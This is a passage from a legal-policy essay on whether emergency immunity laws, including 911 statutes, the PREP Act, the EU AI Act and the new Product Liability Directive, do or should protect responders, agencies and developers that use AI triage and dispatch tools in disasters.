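Most of these statutes allow suits for gross negligence, so much depends on how courts recognise it. In the Michigan Court of Appeals case *Wehner v Tri-Hospital Emergency Medical Services Corporation* (2025), Dale Wehner, a 57-year-old who had tested positive for COVID-19, died at home after ambulance crews had twice come and left him there. His family called for help on 3, 5 and 7 October 2021, and he was dead by the third call. Michigan law protects paramedics, other ambulance staff and the agencies that employ them from liability for ordinary negligence while they treat a patient. The trial judge ended the case before trial because he saw no evidence of anything worse.

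The family first argued that the immunity did not apply because the crews had given no treatment. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that taking Wehner's vital signs and recommending pain medication and fluids was treatment, and that the legislature had protected omissions as well as acts. If an AI tool wrongly advised a Michigan crew to leave a patient at home, the crew and the agency would presumably have the same protection. It is less clear whether the developer would, because the statute lists medical occupations.

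The court reversed on gross negligence, which in Michigan means conduct "so reckless as to demonstrate a substantial lack of concern" for whether someone gets hurt. No amount of evidence of ordinary carelessness is enough. The family's case survived because the evidence conflicted on whether Wehner had refused to go to hospital. Each crew member testified that he was ill enough to need hospital care but refused to go. His son remembered a paramedic saying that it was probably just COVID, that his father should be fine and that the hospitals were full. His widow told the 911 dispatcher much the same on the morning she found him dead. The signature on the first refusal form read "Sehren". The signatures on both forms bore times after the crews had left, and a handwriting examiner concluded that Wehner had not signed them.

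According to the family, the crews knew that he was in danger, told him otherwise and then covered it up. The court found only that reasonable jurors could disagree about whether this happened. A surge in patients did not excuse the crews at this stage, although the paramedic had joked to the son that this was the twentieth COVID call of the day.

What the crews knew mattered more than how large their mistake was, and AI tools change what people know. If a tool had ranked Wehner as low risk and the crews had believed it, they could not have testified that he was gravely ill, and the family's case would have been much weaker. If the tool had flagged him as high risk and the crews had left him anyway, the logged alert would have made the family's case stronger than it was.

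In the flood, the call-taker who accepted a plausible ranking was at most ordinarily negligent. If the developer had warned the director in its documents that nobody had tested the tool on disaster calls, a jury might think she was reckless to switch it on, even though the alternative was leaving calls unanswered. The developer would face a serious risk of liability if its staff had seen the tool misrank panicked callers and the company had sold it to emergency centres without a warning.

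### The PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects far more than any of the 911 statutes. It shields the makers and users of certain medical products ("covered countermeasures") from almost every claim for damages under state or federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19* (2021) explains that this protection applies only once the US Secretary of Health and Human Services publishes a declaration. The declaration must identify the disease or threat, the period, the population and the area for which each product is protected. The COVID-19 declaration took effect on 4 February 2020 and covered the whole country.

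A defendant must then show that it is a covered person. Covered persons include manufacturers and distributors of the product, health professionals who prescribe, administer or dispense it, and "program planners", such as state and local governments that supervise its use. The employees and agents of all of these are also covered. In 2020 the health department's top lawyer said that private businesses can be program planners too.

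The claim must be for a loss connected with the product, but the connection can arise at almost any stage, from design and clinical testing to marketing and use. *The PREP Act* (Lipp, 2021), a guide for defence lawyers, gives an example from the COVID-19 declaration, where the Secretary thought that a person who slipped and fell in a shop while visiting it for a countermeasure could not sue over poor crowd control.

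Finally, the product must be a covered countermeasure. Drugs, biological products and devices qualify if they have an emergency use authorization (EUA), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may give to an unapproved product when there is no adequate approved alternative. Products for fighting an epidemic also qualify if they have ordinary FDA approval or clearance, or are in an FDA-regulated trial.

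The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, and during the pandemic it granted emergency use authorizations to a few AI tools, including one that predicts which intensive-care patients are about to deteriorate. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* confirms that products authorized for emergency use count as countermeasures, so the developer of such a tool has a strong argument that the PREP Act protects it. A program that a hospital wrote for itself during the pandemic and never submitted to the FDA would not normally qualify. Oddly, a patient would then lose the right to sue over the tool that regulators examined but keep it for the one they never saw.

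Suppose a hospital used an authorized tool during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the tool did not flag a man whose lungs were failing. The statute covers the developer as a manufacturer, the nurse who relied on the score as a health professional, and death as a loss. The dispute would be over whether the family's claim arises from a countermeasure's "administration to or the use by an individual", as the statute requires for immunity. The family could argue that nobody administered anything to him, and that he died because he did not get ordinary care in time while a computer ran in the background. The defendants could argue that the hospital used the tool on him in the only way it can be used, that his death had a causal link to its design, and that the health department defines administration broadly enough to include decisions directly related to delivering countermeasures. The defendants'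 argument looks stronger, since Congress expressly extended the immunity to diagnostic devices, which often harm patients by missing something.

The use of an unauthorized tool might also be protected if the tool guided decisions about a covered countermeasure. Hospitals short of ventilators had to choose who would get one, and many ventilators were covered countermeasures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025), the department amended its declaration in December 2020 to state that the immunity may apply when someone was not given a countermeasure, for example because it was in short supply. Under that reading, a hospital that followed an AI score and gave its last ventilator to another patient could be immune from a suit by the family of the patient who went without, because the claim would be about the ventilator. The score's developer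 would have a weaker claim to protection, because it neither made the ventilator nor decided who got it.

In April 2020 the department's lawyers read the Act even more broadly, as extending immunity to people who could reasonably have believed a product was covered, even if it was not. Their opinions lack the force of law, although the December amendment incorporated them into the declaration. A court would have to decide how much weight to give them before a hospital could rely on them for protection when using a tool it wrongly thought the FDA had authorized.

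The only exception to the immunity is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which Congress defined very narrowly. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing there was no legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that would very probably outweigh any benefit. Gross negligence under Michigan law, for which the Wehner family had enough evidence to reach a jury, falls well short of this. A developer that rushed out a badly tested triage tool to save lives would not meet the definition, however reckless it was, because it had no wrongful purpose.

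The procedure makes such claims even harder. As Lipp explains, a plaintiff must first apply to a federal compensation fund and then sue in a single federal court in Washington, D.C., with an affidavit from a doctor who did not treat the patient. The plaintiff cannot demand the defendant's documents until the judges have refused to dismiss the case. This last rule matters a great deal for AI, because evidence that a developer knew its tool was failing is likely to be in the developer's own test results. A manufacturer also has a complete defence on matters the FDA regulates unless the government has already taken successful enforcement action against it, and withdrawing the product's EUA is not enough.

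None of this helps anyone in the flood case. An EUA must rest on one of four findings set out in HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026): a heightened risk of a domestic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a material threat of the same kind, an attack on US forces, or a public health emergency that involves such an agent or a disease it may cause. The last of these covers infectious diseases, so a cholera outbreak after a flood might qualify, but drowning does not. The other kinds of countermeasure are products for epidemics, products against attacks with such agents, and respirators. In any case, a program that decides which house gets a boat would be hard to describe as a medical device.

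The PREP Act may therefore cover AI broadly in a pandemic but hardly at all in an earthquake, wildfire or flood. Its coverage is shrinking even for COVID-19, since FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026) gives 26 December 2026 as the end date for the remaining device EUAs. Outside medicine, the most similar federal law is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism technology that the government has vetted.

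### Europe relaxes approval but not liability

The European Union's AI Act lists three kinds of emergency tools as high-risk in Annex III, point 5(d): those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, those that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them, and those that triage patients in emergency health care. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. Developers of call-ranking tools carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector.

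These duties have not yet begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for tools on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems that public authorities use, but that date probably applies only to systems already on the market when the duties begin.

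Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national regulator authorize the use of a high-risk system for a limited period while its conformity assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. When there is a specific and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities may start using the system first and request authorization during or after its use. If the flood had happened in the EU, a director with the status of a civil protection authority could have done what the invented director did.

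Under the Article 46 exception, the regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The developer need not have finished its assessment, but a tool that would have failed it is still unlawful. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the tool at once and discard everything it produced, though in a flood the rescue boats would already have gone out. Article 46 seems to have applied since August 2026, even though the duties to which it is an exception do not start until December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 46 is in the fifth.

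Medical devices have their own emergency exception. Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority allow the use of a specific device that has not gone through its conformity assessment, if this is in the interest of public health or patients' safety or health. The permission is valid only in that country, but the European Commission can extend it to the whole Union for a limited time. Software that reads chest scans to pick out the sickest patients in an epidemic would fall under Article 59 instead of Article 46. Unlike an American EUA, the exception does not depend on a particular kind of threat, so a hospital could in principle benefit from it after an earthquake.

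An American EUA brings PREP Act immunity if a declaration is in force. The European permissions under Article 46 and Article 59 determine only whether a product may be used and do not change who pays if it injures someone.

EU liability law is about to become stricter for developers. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. In the United States, plaintiffs must still first persuade a court that software is a product.

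A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several factors, including reasonably foreseeable uses and, for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. The latter could be important for emergency tools, because a program sold to get help quickly to people in danger fails at its purpose when it sends a drowning woman to the back of the queue. A court might not find the tool defective over one missed call in thousands, since no ranking can be perfect, but it very well might if there were a pattern of missed disaster calls.

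The directive also eases the problem of proof that defeated many plaintiffs in the American software cases. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claimant makes a plausible case, and it can presume a defect if the developer does not comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The developer may try to rebut the presumption. The flood family's remaining difficulty would be the shortage of boats, which is unrelated to the software's complexity.

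A developer has several defences, but having rushed the product out is not one of them. One defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It fails if the defect came from software updates, or from missing safety updates, that were within the developer's control. Another applies when the product is defective precisely because it complies with a legal requirement. It would not help here, because Article 46 only permits a tool to be used and does not require any particular design. The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what one company had time to find out. A developer could hardly rely on it if running the tool on recordings of disaster calls would have revealed the defect. Member states may also withhold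 this defence in some circumstances.

A European government also cannot easily add its own emergency immunity, because the directive does not allow contracts or national laws to limit the developer's liability to the injured person. The EU applied the same principle to emergency medicines. Its 2001 medicines directive required member states to protect manufacturers and health professionals from liability when authorities recommend an unauthorised medicine against a spreading disease, but it expressly left liability for defective products in place.

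The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who writes a mapping tool during a flood and publishes the code would usually be exempt. A company that gives away its commercial product during a disaster would still be subject to the directive, which covers products supplied in the course of business even when they are free.

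The EU Product Liability Directive covers only manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does not apply to the deployer or the responder. Claims against the county or the call-taker would depend on national law, which in Germany makes public emergency services liable for ordinary negligence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made such claims easier to prove where AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

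The table sets out what each law protects and which claims remain.

| Law | Protected parties | Protected activity | What they can still be sued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, call centres | Centres, their staff and their vendors | Running the 911 system, including call taking and dispatch | Gross negligence or worse, and ordinary negligence as far as insurance covers it |
| North Carolina, system providers | Phone companies, 911 system providers and their vendors | Developing, adopting and running the 911 system | Wanton or wilful misconduct |
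| Rhode Island | 911 operators | Giving emergency assistance | Gross negligence or worse |
| Tennessee | 911 boards, local governments and trained dispatch staff | Running the district, taking calls and dispatching | Gross negligence |
| Louisiana | 911 districts, sheriffs and "service providers", which may or may not include AI vendors | Developing, designing and running 911 services | Gross negligence or worse |
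| New York | Mobile carriers, intermediaries and their vendors | Sending emergency alerts, or failing to | Unreasonable conduct or bad faith |
| Michigan | Ambulance staff and agencies | Treating a patient | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| PREP Act | Makers, distributors, program planners and health professionals | Making and using covered countermeasures, including devices with an EUA | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
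| EU AI Act, Article 46, and Medical Device Regulation, Article 59 | Nobody, as these relax approval only | None | Whatever national law and the Product Liability Directive allow |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, though developers have some defences | None | A defective product, even without fault |

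## The case for extending emergency protection to AI tools

Almost nobody has argued directly for adding AI tools to the list of people and products that emergency law already protects, though it may look like a small step. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) surveys the uses and ethics of AI in disaster management and considers liability only briefly, at the end. Anyone making the case has to borrow most of it from arguments for protecting volunteers, doctors, vaccine makers or AI companies in general.

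The closest thing to a direct argument is Miers and Yeh's opinion piece, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They think chatbots have become a kind of first aid for people in distress, and that holding companies liable for these conversations could leave users worse off. But much of the benefit they describe goes to people who are struggling without being in crisis. Robson's *Responding to Liability* (2012) looked at ways to reduce tort liability for digital volunteers, such as people who map a disaster from their own computers. *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024) attributes rescue teams' reluctance to use robots to fear of lawsuits, but recommends clearer legislation rather than immunity.

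### Why ordinary negligence law can look too harsh

A call-taker has seconds to make a decision that a jury may later review for days, knowing who died. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. They told another group that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Most said yes, and warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. Telling jurors to allow for the emergency, as the sudden emergency doctrine requires, may therefore not help a defendant much, but immunity can keep the case from reaching a jury.

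Hindsight affects juries in ordinary cases too, though, and nobody proposes immunity for every surgeon and lorry driver. The best reply is probably that the less time a defendant had to decide, the more the jury knows that she didn't know then. This strongly supports protecting the call-taker, but not a company that had months to decide.

Supporters can also object to comparing the tool with a perfect dispatcher. On the night of the flood, the alternative was dozens of people on hold, some of whom might never have got through. CRASAR (2015), a disaster-robotics centre, published a post that called it unethical not to use unmanned vehicles in emergencies, because they speed up the response. The post was not about liability, but the same reasoning applies. If a tool gets more people rescued than the queue would have, it seems odd to hold its users liable for the one caller it misjudged.

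The comparison is more convincing for callers as a group than for the woman who drowned, since the tool may have moved her back in the queue. Supporters can reply that any way of ordering calls leaves somebody last. That is a good reply if the tool did better than the queue, but nobody knew during the flood whether it did, because nobody had tested it on disaster calls.

Developers also have a financial argument. Suppose the county pays $50,000 a year for its licence, and in one night the tool gets boats to ten people who would otherwise have drowned but sends one woman to the back of the queue. The ten survivors pay the developer nothing extra. If the woman's family wins $1 million, the developer loses twenty years of fees, even though its tool saved far more people than it harmed. The developer would owe this only if a court found it negligent or its tool defective, and it could buy insurance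 or raise its price. But those costs would still fall on a product that mainly benefits people who never pay for it.

### What lawmakers accepted for volunteers

After disasters, architects and engineers inspect damaged buildings, often for free, and tell people whether it is safe to go home. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) argues in its *Good Samaritan State Statute Compendium* that they should not have to worry about lawsuits when they do this, and that the laws protecting other volunteers may not cover them. The AIA's model statute protects licensed architects and engineers who work unpaid at an official's request in a declared emergency, and for up to 90 days afterwards. It excludes only wanton, wilful or intentional misconduct, so it might protect even gross negligence. The American Medical Association has similar model principles for physicians who give emergency help, but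 they do not protect gross negligence.

Lewis, who works for an insurer of design firms, writes in *Who Protects the Good Samaritans?* that 36 states specifically protect architects and engineers. He recalls that New York firms that volunteered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended up in huge lawsuits that had little or nothing to do with their work. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, architects and engineers in New York and New Jersey feared similar lawsuits. By contrast, after tornadoes hit Alabama in 2011, many felt safe enough to help and inspected thousands of buildings, which Lewis credits to the state's 2005 law.

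But the Alabama provision that the AIA reprints protects volunteers only if they acted as a reasonably prudent person would have, so, like New York's immunity for emergency alerts, it adds little to ordinary negligence law. If the provision read the same way in 2011, it may have encouraged people to volunteer more by reassuring them than by changing their legal position. A legislature could offer call-takers similar reassurance by stating that reasonably relying on an AI tool in a disaster is not negligent, which would do very little to limit injured people's claims.

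Legislatures are still adding protections of this kind. *2025 Wisconsin Act 41* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025) gives 911 centres and dispatchers immunity when they transfer a caller to the national suicide and crisis line. In a busy centre, software could soon be deciding where to send such calls.

### Protecting the responder

The strongest support for the narrowest version comes from the early weeks of COVID-19, when hospitals expected to run out of ventilators. Harvard law professors Glenn Cohen and Andrew Crespo and critical care specialist Douglas White urged states to copy a Maryland law that protects health-care providers who act in good faith during a proclaimed catastrophic health emergency. In Harvard Law Today's *Emergency statutes must be passed to protect doctors and hospitals*, Crespo called the risk of liability low and expected doctors who followed accepted triage protocols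 to meet the standard of care. He still wanted a statute, partly because doctors are sensitive to even a small risk of being sued. A workshop speaker in the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022) likewise said that many clinicians fear legal consequences even when they follow state triage guidelines, but he warned that overly broad immunity can infringe on the rights of patients with legitimate claims.

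Clinicians who follow White's protocol already rely on a score, because it ranks patients partly by an objective measure of how ill they are. Replacing the protocol with an AI tool mainly changes who has approved the score, and no public body had approved the flood tool for any use. Maryland's attorney general gave the firmest assurance to providers who follow mandatory state protocols, and thought the law "likely" covered voluntary ones that the state had approved.

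Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, has objected even to this version. As quoted in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), he thought it would be hard to justify making people essentially immune just because they rely on an AI system. Supporters can agree with him, because the flood and the dozens of people waiting excuse the call-taker, who would deserve the same protection if she had followed a laminated card instead of using AI.

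Protecting only the responder also does little to limit the family's legal options. Employers usually cannot claim an immunity that belongs personally to an employee, so the family could often still sue the county for the call-taker's mistake, subject to the county's own immunities.

### Adding the deployer

Cohen and Crespo wanted hospitals protected as well, and Maryland's definition of a provider includes most health-care facilities. The practical reason to protect institutions is that the agency, not the nurse or call-taker, decides whether to use a tool. The director on the night of the flood had to choose between an untested tool and unanswered phones. If she expects a lawsuit over using the tool but not over unanswered calls, she may leave it off even when she thinks it would save lives.

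Agencies make many of their decisions long before a disaster. LGNZ, the association of New Zealand's local councils, has asked for liability protection to extend to good-faith preparation before an emergency is declared. Read literally, that could cover a county that buys an AI dispatch tool well before any disaster.

The argument is weaker here than it was for the call-taker, because before the flood the county could have tried the tool on recordings of old disaster calls. So for those months, an untested tool should be compared with a tested one rather than with unanswered phones. LGNZ's proposal does not obviously help either, since failing to run a trial is hardly preparation. Supporters can say that a small county may have nobody able to run a trial, but it could have asked the developer or a larger neighbouring county for help.

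### Adding the developer

A developer has the weakest claim to emergency protection. It worked without time pressure, knows more than anyone about how the tool was tested, and can usually decide whom to sell to. Supporters would protect it anyway, mostly to keep tools available, because protecting the director and the call-taker does no good if no company will sell them the tool.

Protecting the call-taker and the county can also make the developer's position worse, because it becomes the only defendant left to sue and in some states may owe the county's share of the loss as well as its own. A legislature that protects the other two therefore has some reason to protect the developer too, even if only by limiting its share.

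Human advisers face a similar gap. ASPR TRACIE, a US health department resource centre, warns that liability protections in a crisis may cover only people who provide care. An expert who advises another hospital by phone, or helps a state write its guidelines for allocating resources, may not be protected, and the centre says this can hold back consistent crisis guidance. A company whose software recommends which patient to treat first is in much the same position as that expert, except that it gives the same advice to thousands of people.

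Supporters can accept that a paid vendor is not a Good Samaritan and rely instead on the PREP Act, which protects companies that sold vaccines and drugs at a profit. Bexis, a blogger and lawyer who defends drug and device makers, quotes the Congressional Research Service's explanation that Congress judged immunity necessary so that potentially life-saving products would be "efficiently developed, deployed, and administered". In *Willsey v. United States* (2024), by Bexis's summary, a federal court held that the Act applies regardless of good faith. Another court, in *Maney v. Brown* (2024), extended the immunity to decisions about who should get scarce products first, which is close to what a triage tool does.

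Some states have also protected paid help in disasters. A Delaware statute, reprinted by the AIA, covers any company that does work or supplies material under a contract with the state or a county, if the parties signed the contract because the governor declared an emergency or to comply with the state's emergency law. The company loses this protection only if it intentionally causes harm or shows wilful or wanton disregard for others' rights. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a few states that protect clinicians in disasters whether or not they are paid.

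So companies can be paid and still receive immunity when lawmakers want to secure supply. The PREP Act is still an imperfect model for dispatch software, because Congress wrote it for medical products and paired the immunity with a fund for injured people. Supporters of immunity for AI who cite the Act should say whether they also want its other provisions, such as the fund. Their case would also be stronger if they showed that vendors would withdraw from emergency work without protection, because a company that would sell the tool anyway doesn't need immunity.

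### AI liability shield bills

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. According to its findings, uncertainty about liability for AI errors hinders responsible use by professionals. The bill would make a developer immune when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses its product to serve a client and the product errs. To qualify, the developer must publish the main instructions that govern the product's behaviour and a model card, which describes its training data, tests and limits. It must also tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes. A developer that does not update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new failure loses immunity for harm that results from the omission. The immunity never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct.

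The RISE Act contains nothing about emergencies, and it protects developers before professionals, the reverse of the emergency argument. Senator Cynthia Lummis' office stressed in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to check the system's output. A triage nurse in an overwhelmed hospital would remain liable, while the company that sold her the tool would not. AIP's science policy tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

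*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes an Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability when their products contribute to a catastrophe. The bill would apply to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses. Its competitor Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get near-total protection just for publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report.

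The threshold would produce strange results in disaster work. A developer could be fully liable for the one death in the flood, yet possibly immune if its evacuation model sent a hundred people into the water. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to a committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Legislators instead passed a measure, supported by AI companies, that requires independent safety audits (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026).

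National politicians have since moved further away from shields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified that developers' liability is the best guarantee of safety (Wright 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, he complained that AI companies were warning of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This debate is mostly about catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, though, and a shield limited to declared disasters would raise different issues.

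### How this position would decide the flood case

Every version would protect the call-taker, who was at most ordinarily negligent.

If the protection included deployers, the county would probably not be liable for switching the tool on that night. Its liability for not testing the tool beforehand would depend on when the protection began. If it began when the river rose, the family could still sue over the months before. If it covered those months too, the family would have to show something like gross negligence.

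The developer's liability would depend on which law the legislature copied. Under a rule like Delaware's, a licence signed before the flood might not count as an emergency contract. Under the RISE Act, the developer would have to show that it had clearly told users about the limits it knew of. It would also have to show that the call-taker was a learned professional with the drowning woman as her client, which would be hard to do. Under a rule like the PREP Act's, the family could sue only for wilful misconduct, so a developer that had merely tested too little would not be liable. If all three parties had that protection, the family would probably recover nothing unless the legislature had also copied the PREP Act's compensation fund.

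## The case for keeping ordinary liability

Opponents of emergency immunity argue that negligence law already accounts for emergencies, because courts compare someone who acted in a crisis with a reasonable person in the same crisis. On this view, immunity mostly helps defendants who acted unreasonably, and the people they hurt bear the loss. Almost nobody has made this case about emergency AI in particular. The arguments come mainly from critics of immunity for doctors and from research ethicists, while consumer groups have campaigned against liability shields for AI companies in general.

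### What a careful responder has to fear

Annas, a health lawyer, and Crosby, a physician, argue in *Standard Racism* that "crisis standards of care" is a misleading term because the ordinary standard already takes circumstances into account. The law expects a doctor who answers a flight attendant's call for help to do what a reasonable doctor would do with the equipment on the plane, so flying needs no special standard of care. Carl Schultz, an emergency physician who has written on the subject with Annas, adds in *Physician's Weekly* that a lower standard would not end lawsuits, since patients could still sue a doctor who fell below it.

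The same reasoning covers the call-taker in the flood, who has no need of immunity unless she acted unreasonably.

In *Liability Protection Not Absolute for ED Volunteers* (2020), Mark Rothstein, a bioethics and law professor, writes that there have been no lawsuits against health-care providers for harm during public health emergencies. That cannot be right for hospitals, because the family in the *LaCoste* case sued one after Hurricane Katrina. It is more plausible for volunteers, who were his main subject. Dispatchers are in a different position, since families sue over 911 calls even on ordinary days. If lawsuits are that rare, providers have little need for immunity, but patients also lose little from it, so the rarity of lawsuits does not settle whether to grant it.

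### Testing in calm conditions

The developer cannot plead haste or surprise, because it did its work long before the flood and emergency centres buy software partly for floods. In a negligence case, a court would mainly ask whether the developer should have tested the software more.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a yearly test on recordings of disaster calls would cost the developer $100,000 and prevent an average of one death every two years across all the counties that use the tool. If a jury would value each death at $1 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, and skipping the test is clearly negligent.

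Whether the test also saves the developer money depends on how many families would win. If one in four won, the developer would owe an average of $125,000 a year, more than the test costs. If one in ten won, it would owe $50,000, and a company that looked only at its own costs would skip the test. Few negligent injuries lead to claims, so ordinary liability may give developers less incentive to test than its defenders assume. But an immune developer would owe nothing for careless testing, however many people died.

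Relaxing liability matters more where other checks are weak. A company with an emergency use authorization can supply a medical product on less evidence than usual and may also have PREP Act immunity. No American agency has to approve dispatch software before a county buys it, so the pressure to test comes mostly from buyers and the threat of lawsuits. Buyers are not always demanding. Seattle's fire department, for example, left a warning about bias unaddressed for four years.

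### Against lowering the standard of evidence

In April 2020 the philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman published *Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism* in *Science*. In Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Kimmelman defined research exceptionalism as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting". He told Contagion that he had expected the pandemic to amplify the usual problems in research, but was also seeing "more excuses being made for these problems".

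London and Kimmelman start from the purpose of research, which is to reduce uncertainty so that doctors and officials can make better decisions. A crisis makes the answers more urgent but does not make it easier to tell whether a drug works. They then challenge three common reasons for relaxing the rules.

Flawed studies use up patients, staff and money that better studies need, according to a paper that rejects the argument that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. McGill University's *COVID 19 treatments and vaccines* explains in its account of the paper that when hundreds of small studies run at once, some will also find by chance that a useless drug works.

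Some doctors also object to randomised trials in a deadly outbreak because the comparison group does not get the new treatment. But if informed experts disagree about whether the treatment is better, nobody is withholding something known to help. London, Omotade and colleagues (2018) made this point about Ebola in *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency*. They noted that 90% of new interventions never prove effective for any condition, so doctors should not presume that an untried one will help.

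London and Kimmelman reject the last reason, that researchers in a crisis need a free hand, because uncoordinated studies compete for the same patients. *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020) lists their advice, which includes testing several treatments side by side under one shared plan and avoiding small studies without control groups. They also want every trial, even in a pandemic, to address an important question with a rigorous design, follow an analysis plan fixed in advance, report its results fully and have a realistic chance of finishing in time. They conclude that urgency and scarcity "heighten the responsibility" of researchers to maintain standards.

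None of this was about software or lawsuits, but much of it applies here. The director had no good reason to presume that the tool would do better than the queue. Using it for every call would also have taught her little, because she would have had nothing to compare it with. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020), which opposes ethical shortcuts in pandemic research, distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from strict uncertainty, where they know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. The director faced strict uncertainty, because she could guess that the tool might misrank someone but had no idea how often.

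Shared trials would also weaken the excuse that a small county has nobody to run a test. Several counties could pool their recordings of past disasters and have one team test every vendor's tool on them.

The analogy is weaker for the director's decision that night. London and Kimmelman were advising people who had weeks to design a study, while the director had perhaps minutes. But London and colleagues stressed that planning has to happen between epidemics, and the county did have time to plan. The 90% figure is also for new medical treatments, and a tool that already sorts ordinary calls well may have better odds.

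### The people who cannot refuse the tool

A 911 caller does not know that software will rank her call, and she cannot choose another emergency centre. Most people who took a COVID-19 vaccine had more control, because they could have declined it. Solbakk and colleagues point out that international human rights law forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their consent, even in a public emergency. Using an untested tool on live calls exposes callers to a similar risk without their consent, though it is probably not an experiment in that legal sense.

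The risk may also fall unevenly. Rothstein (2010), in *Malpractice Immunity for Volunteer Physicians in Public Health Emergencies*, argued that such immunity discriminates against poor people. Annas and Crosby explain that shortages are most likely in hospitals that serve poor and minority communities, so a lower standard would mostly apply to those hospitals' patients.

Weismann and Holder (2021), in *Ruthless Utilitarianism?*, make the most detailed version of this argument, about COVID-19 triage protocols. Many states planned to ration ventilators by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which adds up how badly six organ systems are failing, and patients with higher scores generally got lower priority. In a review of 26 states' guidelines, 15 recommended using the score. Its kidney component uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher levels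 on average. They are also three times as likely as white patients to have end-stage kidney disease, partly because doctors have often diagnosed them late. Weismann and Holder argue that the score would therefore penalise these patients a second time for the poor care they had already received.

The American College of Chest Physicians also advised against using SOFA for triage because it was unlikely to predict outcomes accurately enough, especially for COVID-19 patients. But Weismann and Holder studied the wording of six states' plans, and of those six, only Arizona had activated its plan by the end of June 2020. They could show a potential for discrimination but not how many patients lost a ventilator as a result.

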